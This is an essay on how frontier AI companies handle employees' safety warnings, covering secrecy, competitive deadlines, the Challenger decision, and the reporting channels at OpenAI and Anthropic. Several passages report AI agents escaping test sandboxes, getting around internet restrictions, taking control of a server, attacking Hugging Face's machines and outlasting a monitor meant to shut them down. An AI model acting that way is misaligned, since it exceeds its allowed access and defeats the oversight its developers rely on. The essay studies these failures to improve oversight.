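AI companies have good reasons not to let everyone read everything. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging systems the year before and taken details from a forum where employees discussed their latest technology. Anthropic's stock market filing lists other dangers, including malicious insiders, job applicants with false identities and employees coerced into leaking, according to Pravda.Ru's *Anthropic S-1 Warns of AI Existential Risks and Shutdown Resistance*.

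As a company grows, it becomes more likely to employ someone who would steal its secrets. If one person in 2,000 would do so given the chance, a company of sixty has about a 3% chance of employing such a person, and a company of 5,300 has about a 93% chance. Trust based on a shared mission offers little protection against someone who is lying about sharing it. The harm could reach well beyond the company, because a thief who copied a model could run it without any safeguards.

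OpenAI had separate Slack workspaces with different permissions by the time French-Owen left. He attributed the secrecy to intense outside interest in the company, and recalled reading company news in the press before anyone announced it internally.

When information is split into such compartments, a danger may be visible only to someone who can see into two of them. The team that maintains the sandbox might know that the update service can reach the internet, while the team that tests the agent knows that it has become good at exploiting such services. Neither fact is very worrying alone, and neither team knows what to ask the other. Restricted access also leaves fewer people to check a warning, and an anonymous reporter is easier to identify if only six people could have seen the document. Employees may be unsure whether they are even allowed to describe the problem to a colleague. OpenAI's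 dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, must have made that question feel more pressing.

Most reasons for secrecy apply to the model itself, its training methods and details that would help an attacker. There is less reason to hide the fact that a test failed or never took place. A company that puts all of this information behind the same permissions loses more warnings than its security requires.

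Secrecy can also limit what researchers publish. Tom Cunningham, an economist who worked on OpenAI's economic research, left in September 2025. According to WIRED's sources, he wrote in an internal farewell message of a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm" (summarised in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, 2025). Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish findings about AI's economic harms, and that this had contributed to at least two departures. The company's chief economist reported to its head of global affairs, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, so the research fell under an executive responsible for the company's public and political standing.

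OpenAI denied suppressing research and said it had expanded the team's work. In a Slack response after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but, as the leading actor in AI, had to take responsibility for outcomes and "build the solutions" as well as raise problems.

Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo names a study that OpenAI blocked. The episode shows that a researcher left, told his colleagues why and got a reply from a senior executive. It is reasonable to suspect that OpenAI shaped its research to suit its interests, and Brundage had complained a year earlier that it was hard to publish on all the topics important to him. But the dispute was about publication, and Cunningham could apparently say what he thought inside the company.

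### Deadlines set by rivals

French-Owen helped to build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which went from its first lines of code to release in seven weeks. He worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and on the last night five people stayed up until four in the morning. He remembers it as a highlight of his career, and nothing in his account suggests that anyone ignored a warning. But anyone who found a problem that night would have had to ask four exhausted colleagues to give up the launch they had been working towards.

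Competition gives companies more to lose from a delay. Thezvi's commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1* concluded that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to speed up its research. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* noted that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, even though Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. The order of the releases doesn't prove that one caused the other.

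Robinson blamed OpenAI's pace for his resignation. On 3 October 2026 he published an essay in The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thought necessary. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving the safeguards. Robinson argued that this approach guarantees periodic failures that grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). One of his examples was a model in training that got around its limits on internet access. The monitoring system was designed to shut the model down, but it only alerted staff.

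Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reported that the former employee thought he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but that the speed of events made this nearly impossible. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Indian Express. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reported that OpenAI was also expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators.

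The reply has some support. L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reported that, days before the essay appeared, OpenAI had held back a new model after it did poorly in safety evaluations, so the company did not always put deadlines first. Robinson saw 12 launches from the inside, which makes him a strong witness to the pace. But the press accounts of his essay don't describe a specific warning from him that a manager ignored, so they are weaker evidence about how OpenAI treats people who object.

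爱范儿 reported that some online commenters dismissed him as a man who had found his conscience after making his money. They wanted departing critics to disclose how much stock they had sold. His wealth may explain why he was able to speak out, but it has no bearing on whether the shutdown mechanism failed.

### The Challenger decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA on a conference call not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that cold would stiffen the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected that seals had been damaged on a warm flight too. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer, then reversed the recommendation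 over their engineers' objections. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), rejected the popular explanation that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to stay on schedule. Engineers first found O-ring damage in November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, although the design allowed for none. They studied the damage, decided that a backup seal left enough margin, and recommended flying again. Each safe return made the next case of damage easier to accept. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat as normal something their original standard ruled out. Because they follow procedure at each step, they never feel that they are breaking a rule.

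Her second concept, structural secrecy, is how an organisation's structure hides information without anyone intending it. Reports of seal damage grew shorter as they moved up through NASA's reviews, and specialists in other parts of the shuttle could not easily judge them. The officials with final authority over the launch never heard about the telephone conference.

Thiokol's engineers did speak up to the right people before the launch. They lost the argument because they had only a worrying pattern and a few data points, and in NASA's culture concerns had to be backed by numbers. Engineers normally had to show that a flight was safe, but that night they felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The engineer with the sandbox, who has only a suspicion, could easily end up in the same position.

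There is little public evidence of the normalisation of deviance at AI companies. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had been outside their test environment for months before anyone noticed, according to TNW, so staff could not have become used to the escape. Showing normalisation would require records of staff who saw smaller escapes, judged them acceptable and carried on. Iterative deployment does create the conditions for it, because a company that expects failures has to decide which ones are tolerable, and each one it survives may make the next seem more tolerable. Treating past survival as evidence of safety is even riskier than it was at NASA, because an AI company replaces its model every few months, whereas the shuttle had flown 24 times with the same basic design.

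Structural secrecy fits AI companies better, because their permissioned workspaces, narrow specialisms and separate owners for separate risks are the kinds of structure Vaughan described. These structures make it likely that some warnings get lost, but no well-documented case at an AI company yet traces a warning from the person who noticed the danger to the point where it was lost.

### Westrum's three kinds of organisation

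Ron Westrum, another sociologist, classified organisations in 2004 by how information moves through them.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders care most about | Personal power | Rules and departmental territory | The mission |
| People who bring bad news | Suffer for it | Get little attention | Receive training and encouragement |
| Contact between departments | Discouraged | Tolerated | Encouraged |
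| After a failure, leaders | Look for a scapegoat | Decide who was at fault | Look for the cause |

The Anthropic employee's remark about Slack and French-Owen's account of how ideas spread at OpenAI both describe generative companies. Cunningham's case is harder to place because nobody seems to have punished him, and he got a considered answer, but he still concluded that he could not do his work there. A company may be generative about product ideas and bureaucratic about research that embarrasses it. Its teams may also differ as much as Edmondson's hospital wards did.

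In Westrum's account, an organisation can respond to a problem by suppressing the news, repairing the immediate fault, or looking for the same fault elsewhere and asking what caused it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack at Black Hat, a security conference, which is not how an organisation Westrum calls pathological would behave. Robinson complains that OpenAI keeps repairing faults one at a time.

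### When trust discourages criticism

Shared beliefs make it easier to object to a detail than to the whole plan. Reporting a leak in the sandbox helps the mission, but an engineer who says the company should not train the model at all is questioning why everyone else is there, and colleagues who trusted that engineer may feel betrayed. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink for this reason. He told Goldman that the majority's opinion and employees' incentives shape which views count as reasonable inside a company, so it is unsurprising when staff conclude that humanity would benefit if their company won the race.

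Outside hostility can make internal criticism less welcome. French-Owen thought that OpenAI attracted a lot of slander and that everyone he met there was trying to do the right thing. Both may be true, but people who feel unfairly attacked are likely to be wary of a colleague who seems to agree with the attackers. Psychological safety within a team does not remove this problem, because its members can be comfortable admitting errors and still unite against someone who doubts the team's purpose.

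Informal access is also unequal. In *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s about the women's movement, Jo Freeman argued that a group without formal structure still has leaders, usually a circle of friends, and that people outside the circle don't know how it makes decisions or whom to ask. In a fast-growing company, the circle is likely to be early employees, who can message a founder directly, while someone hired last month may not know which channel to use.

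French-Owen found that OpenAI's longest-serving staff were also more likely to see the company as a research lab or a nonprofit working for the public good. When they leave, newer staff lose colleagues who could have raised a concern with senior leaders. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reported that Rosie Campbell, a safety researcher who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, cited a shift in culture after pivotal staff left. Robinson was "among the longest-tenured employees" after only three and a half years.

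Access to the founders is least useful when the concern is about a founder. In the 2024 discussion, the Anthropic employee said he would be comfortable going to Dario Amodei, the chief executive, or Daniela Amodei, the president, with any concern he could imagine arising. Another participant pointed out that the board's contact for anonymous reports was Daniela, who is Dario's sister. The employee accepted that complaining to her about Dario might be uncomfortable. He said he would email a different board member and suggest that the company add that option to its procedure.

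## How a formal reporting channel handles a concern

A formal reporting channel is a fixed procedure for receiving a concern, assigning someone to look into it and telling the person who raised it what happened. Unlike a post on Slack, a report creates a case file and makes a particular office responsible for replying. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal channel, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The companies still decide most of the details of how the channel works.

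### The stages of a misconduct report

OpenAI has published the most detailed account of these stages in its *Raising Concerns Policy*, dated 12 January 2026. The policy has one track for misconduct and another for AI safety concerns. Misconduct means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people's health or safety at work. Suppose someone deliberately skipped a containment check that OpenAI's rules require, and the engineer reports it.

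The engineer can report the concern to a manager, HR, Legal, the Compliance team, security investigators or the Integrity Line, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024 and which accepts anonymous reports at any hour (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who receives a report but can't resolve it should pass it to someone who can. Having several options lets people choose a recipient they trust, but a recipient who knows nothing about sandboxes may not see why the report matters. OpenAI also warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague, which is a problem because frightened reporters have good reason to leave out details.

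OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. Until the acknowledgment arrives, an engineer who filed a report can't tell whether it has been lost or someone is already working on it. An automatic receipt would meet the target before anyone had read the report.

OpenAI confirms there is no conflict of interest before assigning the case. Keeping a report away from the person accused is easy, but other conflicts are harder to spot, such as an investigator whose boss is waiting for the launch or a lawyer whose duty is to the company. Transformer criticised OpenAI's earlier policy because its channels ran through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Compliance now coordinates reports, although Legal can still receive them.

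In triage, the company decides how serious a case is and who should handle it. OpenAI usually assigns a credible allegation to Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team, and may notify the board's Audit Committee. Someone who mostly handles workplace complaints could mistake a containment failure for a quarrel between two engineers.

The investigator then gathers documents and interviews people. A skipped check should be easy to confirm because its result will be missing from the logs. But the interview questions may reveal who complained, and colleagues who know about the inquiry can agree on a story.

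After fact-finding, the investigator or another team decides whether anyone broke a law or a policy. The investigator discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome and any disciplinary action". A manager therefore helps decide what happens after a breach, and that manager may have wanted the test to go ahead on time.

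OpenAI tells the reporter when it has resolved the issue and, unless there are extenuating circumstances, gives an update within 30 days of the report. Privacy and legal duties limit what the company can share. An engineer who hears only that the case is closed may conclude that nothing happened, even if the company disciplined someone. Colleagues hear nothing, so a successful report does little to change the belief that reporting is useless.

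Finally, OpenAI may contact the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing certain kinds of cases, including harassment and retaliation, to ask about further retaliation. That is probably too early to catch some retaliation, because a poor performance review or a missed promotion could come six months later, and coworkers may take as long to stop sharing information with someone they see as a troublemaker.

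### OpenAI's track for safety concerns

In OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the AI safety entry in the list of reportable matters covered only violations of laws, regulations or company policies. The 2026 version covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's models, products or services could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include weak safeguards, gaps in the launch process and new risks from a model's capabilities. An engineer who agrees that the team ran the containment check but thinks it was too weak can therefore use the channel.

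Safety concerns get a different kind of review, which OpenAI says "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance consults subject experts to find out whether the right people are making the decision and whether they have enough information. If so, the review can end there. Otherwise, Compliance may take the concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal body that advises on the risks of OpenAI's models), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. Compliance tells the reporter when the review ends, and OpenAI warns that not every employee will be satisfied with the result.

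The two-day and 30-day targets, the conflict check and the later contact about retaliation appear only in the part of the policy about misconduct. Compliance may well apply them to safety concerns too, but OpenAI has not promised that it will, so safety concerns have no published deadline.

It is also hard to tell from the outside which track applies. OpenAI treats an intentional violation of its safety policies as misconduct, but it lists "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework" as an example of a safety concern. If somebody skipped the check, the correct track may depend on whether they meant to, and the engineer has only seen that the result is missing.

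Reaching OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group might not settle a concern, because the company's leaders can override the group. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recommended that OpenAI remove this power in its *AI Safety Index* (2026).

A real dispute at OpenAI shows why the question that Compliance asks matters. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees said that no new security measures followed, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times story reprinted by DT Next. A spokesperson said that OpenAI took such concerns seriously and had internal channels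 for them.

The Times saw the messages, so the warning almost certainly reached people with authority. It is less clear that better monitoring would have prevented the attacks. The story describes emails to executives and doesn't mention the Integrity Line. If the two employees had also used it, Compliance might have found that the right executives knew about the concern and had made a decision, and under the policy the review could have ended there.

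### Anthropic's policy on breaches of its safety framework

Anthropic's published policy, which first appeared in December 2025, is narrower and covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's safety framework. Other misconduct falls under policies that Anthropic had not published, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). Anthropic wrote the published policy for employees and board members, although research partners and outside evaluators also seemed able to use the channel.

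In that version, reports went by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the RSP, who was then co-founder Jared Kaplan. An executive in that role understands the technical question and probably has the authority to delay a test, which a compliance officer may not have. But the executive may also have approved the decision being reported. Reports about the officer's conduct went to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so the objection from the 2024 discussion, that she is the chief executive's sister, still applied.

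Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews to monitor how well it follows the policy. AIWI called this a first for a frontier AI company, but had no details of what Anthropic would measure. AIWI was also unsure of the legal basis for Anthropic's statement that the law protects people from retaliation for reporting RSP breaches internally.

Anthropic issued a revised policy to staff in February 2026 and posted it on 24 March. According to Anthropic's update log, the revision expanded the reporting channels, aligned the policy with version 3.0 of the RSP and let employees ask informally about a possible violation. The informal route is probably the most useful change for someone like the engineer. A formal report amounts to an accusation, and a person who has noticed something odd may not be ready to make one. By asking informally, they can find out whether the rule applies before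 deciding whether to report. The new channels would answer the objection about the president only if one of them led to somebody independent of both Amodeis.

According to AIWI, SB 53 requires companies to report on whistleblowing to their officers and directors every quarter, so Anthropic's board should hear about cases at least that often. These reports help directors notice patterns, but most tests would be over before the next report arrived.

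The log listed no further revision of the reporting policy by the end of May, and OpenAI's website still had its January policy in July. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed much faster, with version 3.0 taking effect on 24 February and version 3.4 in place by 8 July. An employee who wants to report a breach first has to work out which version was in force when the breach occurred.

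A more serious limit is that employees can't report a breach of a promise the company has withdrawn. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse what it called RSP version 3.0's "walk-back" of earlier commitments to pause development. One participant in an online discussion of the new version argued that updating a policy is completely different from violating it. That is correct, so the RSP channel is no use to an employee who thinks the update itself is dangerous.

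### The containment concern under both policies

Suppose the engineer works at OpenAI and notices the open connection at eight on a Thursday evening, with the test due at nine the next morning. The engineer messages the manager, who replies that two people have approved the setup and the test will go ahead. At ten o'clock the engineer writes to the Integrity Line.

The engineer will have an acknowledgement by Monday if Compliance treats the report as misconduct and meets its target, but there is no target for safety concerns. The policy also has no procedure for pausing a test during a review, so the agent could have been running for three days by the time anyone reads the message.

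The report could stall again when Compliance looks for an expert. Few people can judge whether this agent would find this service, and two of them have already approved the setup. If Compliance asks one of those two, that person will probably say the sandbox is fine.

If the report does reach a competent outsider, the safety track is better at correcting a manager's ignorance than bad judgement. If the manager had not known about the open connection, the review could have supplied that information. But this manager knew about it and went ahead, so Compliance could find that the right person had made an informed decision and close the case with the connection still open.

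At Anthropic, the engineer would first need to know whether an open connection breaches the RSP. The participant in the online discussion gave several examples of serious violations, including knowingly misleading content in a risk report, excessive redaction of reports for outside reviewers and retaliation against someone who reported a breach. All of them concern how the company makes and documents its decisions. A leak in one sandbox might count if Anthropic had told reviewers that such sandboxes were sealed, but otherwise it might be an ordinary engineering fault.

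Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, and which it uses to comply with SB 53. The leak may fit better there, but Anthropic's published reporting policy is about the RSP. An informal inquiry could settle this quickly if someone answers that evening. If they reply that no rule applies, the concern can go no further through the RSP channel, however dangerous the connection is.

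Anthropic lists two other channels for safety concerns on its Transparency Hub, a public page about its practices. One is an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, and the other is a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. The emergency system is fast enough, but it is unclear whether it covers a flaw in an internal test found before anything has gone wrong. The forum would accept the concern, but nobody there has to answer by morning. The engineer would probably do better to post on Slack and keep asking until someone closed the connection.

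### How anonymity works, and when it fails

In an anonymous channel with two-way messaging, the reporter writes on a website run by an outside supplier and receives a random password. The investigator leaves questions on the site, and the reporter logs in later to answer them. The two can exchange messages for weeks this way without the investigator learning the reporter's name. Anthropic uses a platform from the supplier NAVEX. The Anthropic employee in the 2024 discussion said that staff could reach the site from a personal device or after leaving the company, and could upload documents.

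Two-way messaging lets an investigator ask an anonymous reporter what they meant and report back to them, which isn't possible with an anonymous letter. OpenAI says it cannot use metadata from the Integrity Line to identify a reporter, and that a reporter can refuse a request to meet.

But the platform can hide only the sender's name and device, and the content of the report may still identify them. Suppose five people know about the open connection: the engineer, the two colleagues who approved the setup, the manager, and a technician who maintains the sandbox. If the manager sees the report, four suspects remain. The manager might think each approver is only a fifth as likely to have written it as the engineer or the technician. The manager would then put the chance that the engineer wrote it at 1 / (1 + 1 + 0.2 + 0.2), or about 42%, and would suspect the technician, who did not write the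 report, just as much.

If the engineer had raised the problem with the manager earlier that evening, the manager might think the engineer ten times as likely as the technician to have written the report. The engineer's share of the probability then rises to 10 / 11.4, or about 88%. This creates a conflict within OpenAI's policy, because the company encourages employees to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, and those who do largely give up the chance to be anonymous later.

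Two-way messaging can increase the risk that an anonymous reporter is identified. An investigator may ask when the reporter last saw the setting, without meaning to identify them, and a truthful answer could point to only one person. The company's systems may also record who opened the configuration that evening, and OpenAI's assurance about the Integrity Line's metadata does not cover those records.

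Submitting evidence is also difficult. A cautious engineer would report from a home computer, but moving documents there would take them outside OpenAI's IT system, which the company's policy lists as theft unless the law protects it. OpenAI would presumably not punish someone for sending a file to its own Integrity Line, but the policy has no explicit exception for this. The engineer might therefore describe the configuration without attaching it, which would make the report easier to dismiss.

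OpenAI's formal promises of confidentiality also differ by country. In the European Union, it promises not to share a reporter's identity, or information that would reveal it, beyond authorised staff unless the reporter explicitly consents or the law requires disclosure. Elsewhere, it promises to share information only with a few people who need to know. In a group of five, revealing that somebody has complained about the update service may be enough to identify the reporter, so an investigator in the EU might need the engineer's consent even to tell the team what the complaint is about.

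A careful investigator could reduce the danger by checking every sandbox's connections as a routine audit, so that the questions didn't point to one report. That takes longer, and it works only if the company sometimes runs such audits when no one has complained. The Anthropic employee accepted in 2024 that, beyond its strong commitment not to retaliate, the company could do little for someone who was the only possible source of a report.

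### What other companies disclose

Other frontier AI companies have published less, so much of what outsiders know about their channels comes from the companies' own answers to a Future of Life Institute survey in late 2025. The institute asked who receives reports, how quickly the companies respond and whom they protect. Without the policies themselves, outsiders can't check most of the answers.

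Google DeepMind falls under Google's public Code of Conduct, which lists ways to raise a concern and forbids retaliation. Google told the Future of Life Institute that this code was its public policy, supplemented by several internal ones, but the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) did not accept the code as a public whistleblowing policy. In the survey, Google DeepMind reported stronger terms for safety concerns than OpenAI has published. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90, and that people who report concerns may go to its leaders or to regulators if it misses a deadline. It also said that its whistleblowing staff include AI experts, so the engineer would not have to explain technical terms such as "sandbox".

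Meta's Code of Conduct refers to a Whistleblower and Complaint Policy, but the institute could not find a public copy. The code describes reporting channels and investigations and forbids retaliation, and Meta links publicly to its integrity line. Neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies. In July 2026 the institute rated the quality of Meta's policy as reasonable but said the company had undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

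xAI had not published a policy either. It told the institute that its policy covered violations of laws and regulations, and it did not select the options for breaches of its own safety framework or for other credible safety concerns. If that answer is accurate, the engineer's doubts about the sandbox would fall outside it. xAI accepted anonymous reports but specified no technical measures to protect the reporter's identity. It did say that employees could warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. xAI was not among the companies that answered the institute's next survey, in 2026.

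The institute's index does not include Microsoft, which directs concerns about its safety framework to its existing channels. Meta and Google similarly handle concerns about AI through their general company-wide channels.

### Ordinary discussion and its critics

OpenAI gives two sound reasons for handling most safety concerns through ordinary discussion: judging the concerns takes a lot of context, and people can disagree about them in good faith. A compliance officer who first hears about the sandbox on Monday will understand it less well than the people who built it. A formal inquiry would also treat the two colleagues who approved the setup as suspects, and people who fear blame are slower to admit mistakes, as Edmondson found in hospitals.

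Neither reason helps an employee who has already discussed a concern without resolving it. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) found that the policy gives employees no way to appeal an outcome or go directly to the board's safety committee. The committee could hear the few disputes that Compliance has closed but in which an employee believes many people could die. It could not rehear every dispute about a test, and OpenAI may be right that it can't satisfy everyone. An appeal would not require a formal investigation, since the directors could ask the manager to defend the decision.

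AIWI also questioned how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. In the institute's survey, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI's policy doesn't specify who appoints or can dismiss the head of Compliance, and those facts would matter more than the survey answer if a concern were about the chief executive.

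The same offices that receive warnings also investigate leaks. OpenAI's list of misconduct includes mishandling restricted data, unauthorised disclosure to outsiders and the use of unapproved communication channels. Any company needs to investigate such conduct, but an employee whose safety concern involves restricted data may hesitate to describe it to the people who would investigate the data's misuse. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, and two co-authors argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the company had policed its safety staff and not its own behaviour.

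AIWI's third main criticism is that employees may be unable to enforce the promise of no retaliation. Most American technology workers are employed at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason. Unless the policy creates a binding right, an employee who suffers retaliation may have only the protection the law already gives. AIWI added that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming legal privilege over its discussions of a report, which could keep useful evidence from an employee who sues. The promise still has some value because OpenAI can discipline a manager who retaliates, but it has much less when the person retaliating would also decide on the discipline.

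AIWI therefore advises employees to see an independent lawyer before raising a high-stakes concern. It notes that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the Securities and Exchange Commission involved people who had first reported internally. That figure alone overstates the difference in risk, because internal reports are also much more common. AIWI says that about 75% of successful whistleblowers to the agency had reported internally first. If both percentages described the same group, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't, but the groups differ, so this is only a rough guide. Some gap is expected, because employers can't easily retaliate over reports they don't know about.

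AIWI, which campaigns for stronger channels, judged OpenAI's policy from its text and acknowledged that OpenAI may do more in practice than it has written down. It found that the new policy wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations, and called it the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before receiving the recommendations, so it is unclear how much the criticism influenced the policy.

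Some of the remaining gaps would be easy to close. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that SB 53 requires monthly updates to anyone who uses the internal channel, while OpenAI's policy mentions only the 30-day update and notice of the outcome. OpenAI could add monthly updates to the policy and apply its misconduct deadlines to safety concerns, and neither change would require a formal investigation. An urgent concern like the engineer's would need more, such as an on-call safety officer who could put a test on hold for a few hours while somebody checked the connection.

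## How leaders and boards respond to warnings

Suppose an on-call safety officer puts the engineer's test on hold, and two hours later a network specialist finds that the update service was harmless. The manager can thank the engineer in front of the team, or sigh and ask people to check their facts next time. Either way, the rest of the team learns what would probably happen if they raised a concern.

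The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, warned in its 1996 policy statement *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry to Raise Safety Concerns* that workers may keep quiet about their own concerns if they merely believe that a colleague suffered for raising one. The NRC calls this a chilling effect.

Early responses to warnings matter most because new employees have little else to go on. Laplace's rule of succession estimates a probability from a few cases by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the real ones. An employee who has never seen anyone raise a concern would therefore put the chance of being heard at 1/2. One ignored warning would lower that estimate to 1/3, and a second would lower it to 1/4. An engineer with a 5% risk of losing $2 million in equity has an expected loss of $100,000, so after two ignored warnings, fixing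 the problem would have to be worth $400,000 to justify speaking up, instead of $200,000. But someone who has seen 20 warnings, half of them successful, would lower their estimate only from 50% to about 48% after one more failure.

Employees also see a biased sample of how their company responds to warnings. Suppose a company quietly acts on eight of ten warnings, while the two it ignores turn into arguments that everybody hears about. Starting from a uniform prior, an employee who knew about only those two would put the chance of being heard at 25%, while one who knew about all ten would put it at 75%. A company can correct this with little effort by announcing what it changed after a warning, provided the announcement doesn't expose someone who wanted to stay anonymous.

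### Asking for bad news

Leaders can strongly affect whether people speak up, at least over a short period. In a randomised trial published in 2014, Barzallo Salazar and colleagues had 55 medical students assist a surgeon in a simulated operation. The surgeon encouraged some students to speak up and discouraged the others, then made a deliberate mistake. Of the 28 encouraged students, 23 (82%) spoke up, compared with 8 of the 27 discouraged ones (30%). The trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from encouragement and how much from discouragement, and the students' careers were not at stake.

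Asking employees about problems can also backfire. In 2015, Anita Tucker and Sara Singer published a randomised field study of an 18-month programme in which senior hospital managers visited staff, asked about problems and worked with them on solutions. On average, the programme reduced performance in the 56 work areas that took part. Areas did better when they chose problems that were easy to solve, probably because they then solved more of them, and when a senior manager was responsible for making sure a solution was carried out. When a leader asks for concerns and then does nothing, employees have more reason to believe that speaking up is useless.

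In a field experiment published in 2022, Constantinos Coutifaris and Adam Grant randomly assigned some leaders to ask their teams for feedback and others to share criticism they had already received. A year later, sharing criticism had increased psychological safety, but asking for feedback had not. Interviews suggested that leaders who only asked often became defensive or failed to act. At an AI company, a research lead could start a launch meeting by describing a risk they had misjudged at the previous meeting.

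Even managers who invite objections may hold them against the employees who raise them. In three studies published in 2012, Ethan Burris found that managers rated employees who challenged existing arrangements as worse performers than those who offered supportive suggestions, and were less willing to back the challengers' ideas. A manager can sincerely believe that a poor review has nothing to do with an earlier disagreement, so protecting a dissenter's career requires someone else to check the review.

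### Authority to stop the work

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission and one agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a software server. On 27 June, a security tool detected suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

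On 5 July responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the server, and they took it offline. The tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents got onto the public internet again, and by 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. When the leaders responsible for incident response dealt with the server, they did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

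This history shows that TNW was wrong to report that nobody noticed the escapes for months. It also resembles Vaughan's structural secrecy, because leaders in July lacked information that a team had gathered in May. The June decision is consistent with the normalisation of deviance, since staff saw agents misusing a server and let them continue, but a single decision is not enough evidence to establish a pattern.

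Under a change OpenAI made in August, its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams to a likely breach of an important security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The people who want to continue therefore have to prove that the alert is wrong, whereas the Challenger engineers felt that they had to prove a launch was unsafe.

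The rule soon failed. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, and when it didn't, they were unsure whether to stop it themselves. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That is five times the 30-minute limit. If a rule says several teams should pause a run, each may wait for another to do it, so one named person on each shift should have that duty.

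OpenAI had already promised in its technical report to clarify who can decide to pause or stop such activity. It was also building a system to end tests when staff don't respond to an alert. These measures deal mainly with agents that have misbehaved, but the engineer with the leaky sandbox has found a hole that no agent has used yet.

Written safety cases could help with that kind of concern. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run that uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. OpenAI's case for the run that went wrong had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. If the engineer's team had written down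 the same assumption, the engineer could show that it was false by pointing to the open connection, without anyone first having to agree on how dangerous the agent was.

### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no general way to share such incidents, as Flying's *ASRS* explains. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1975.

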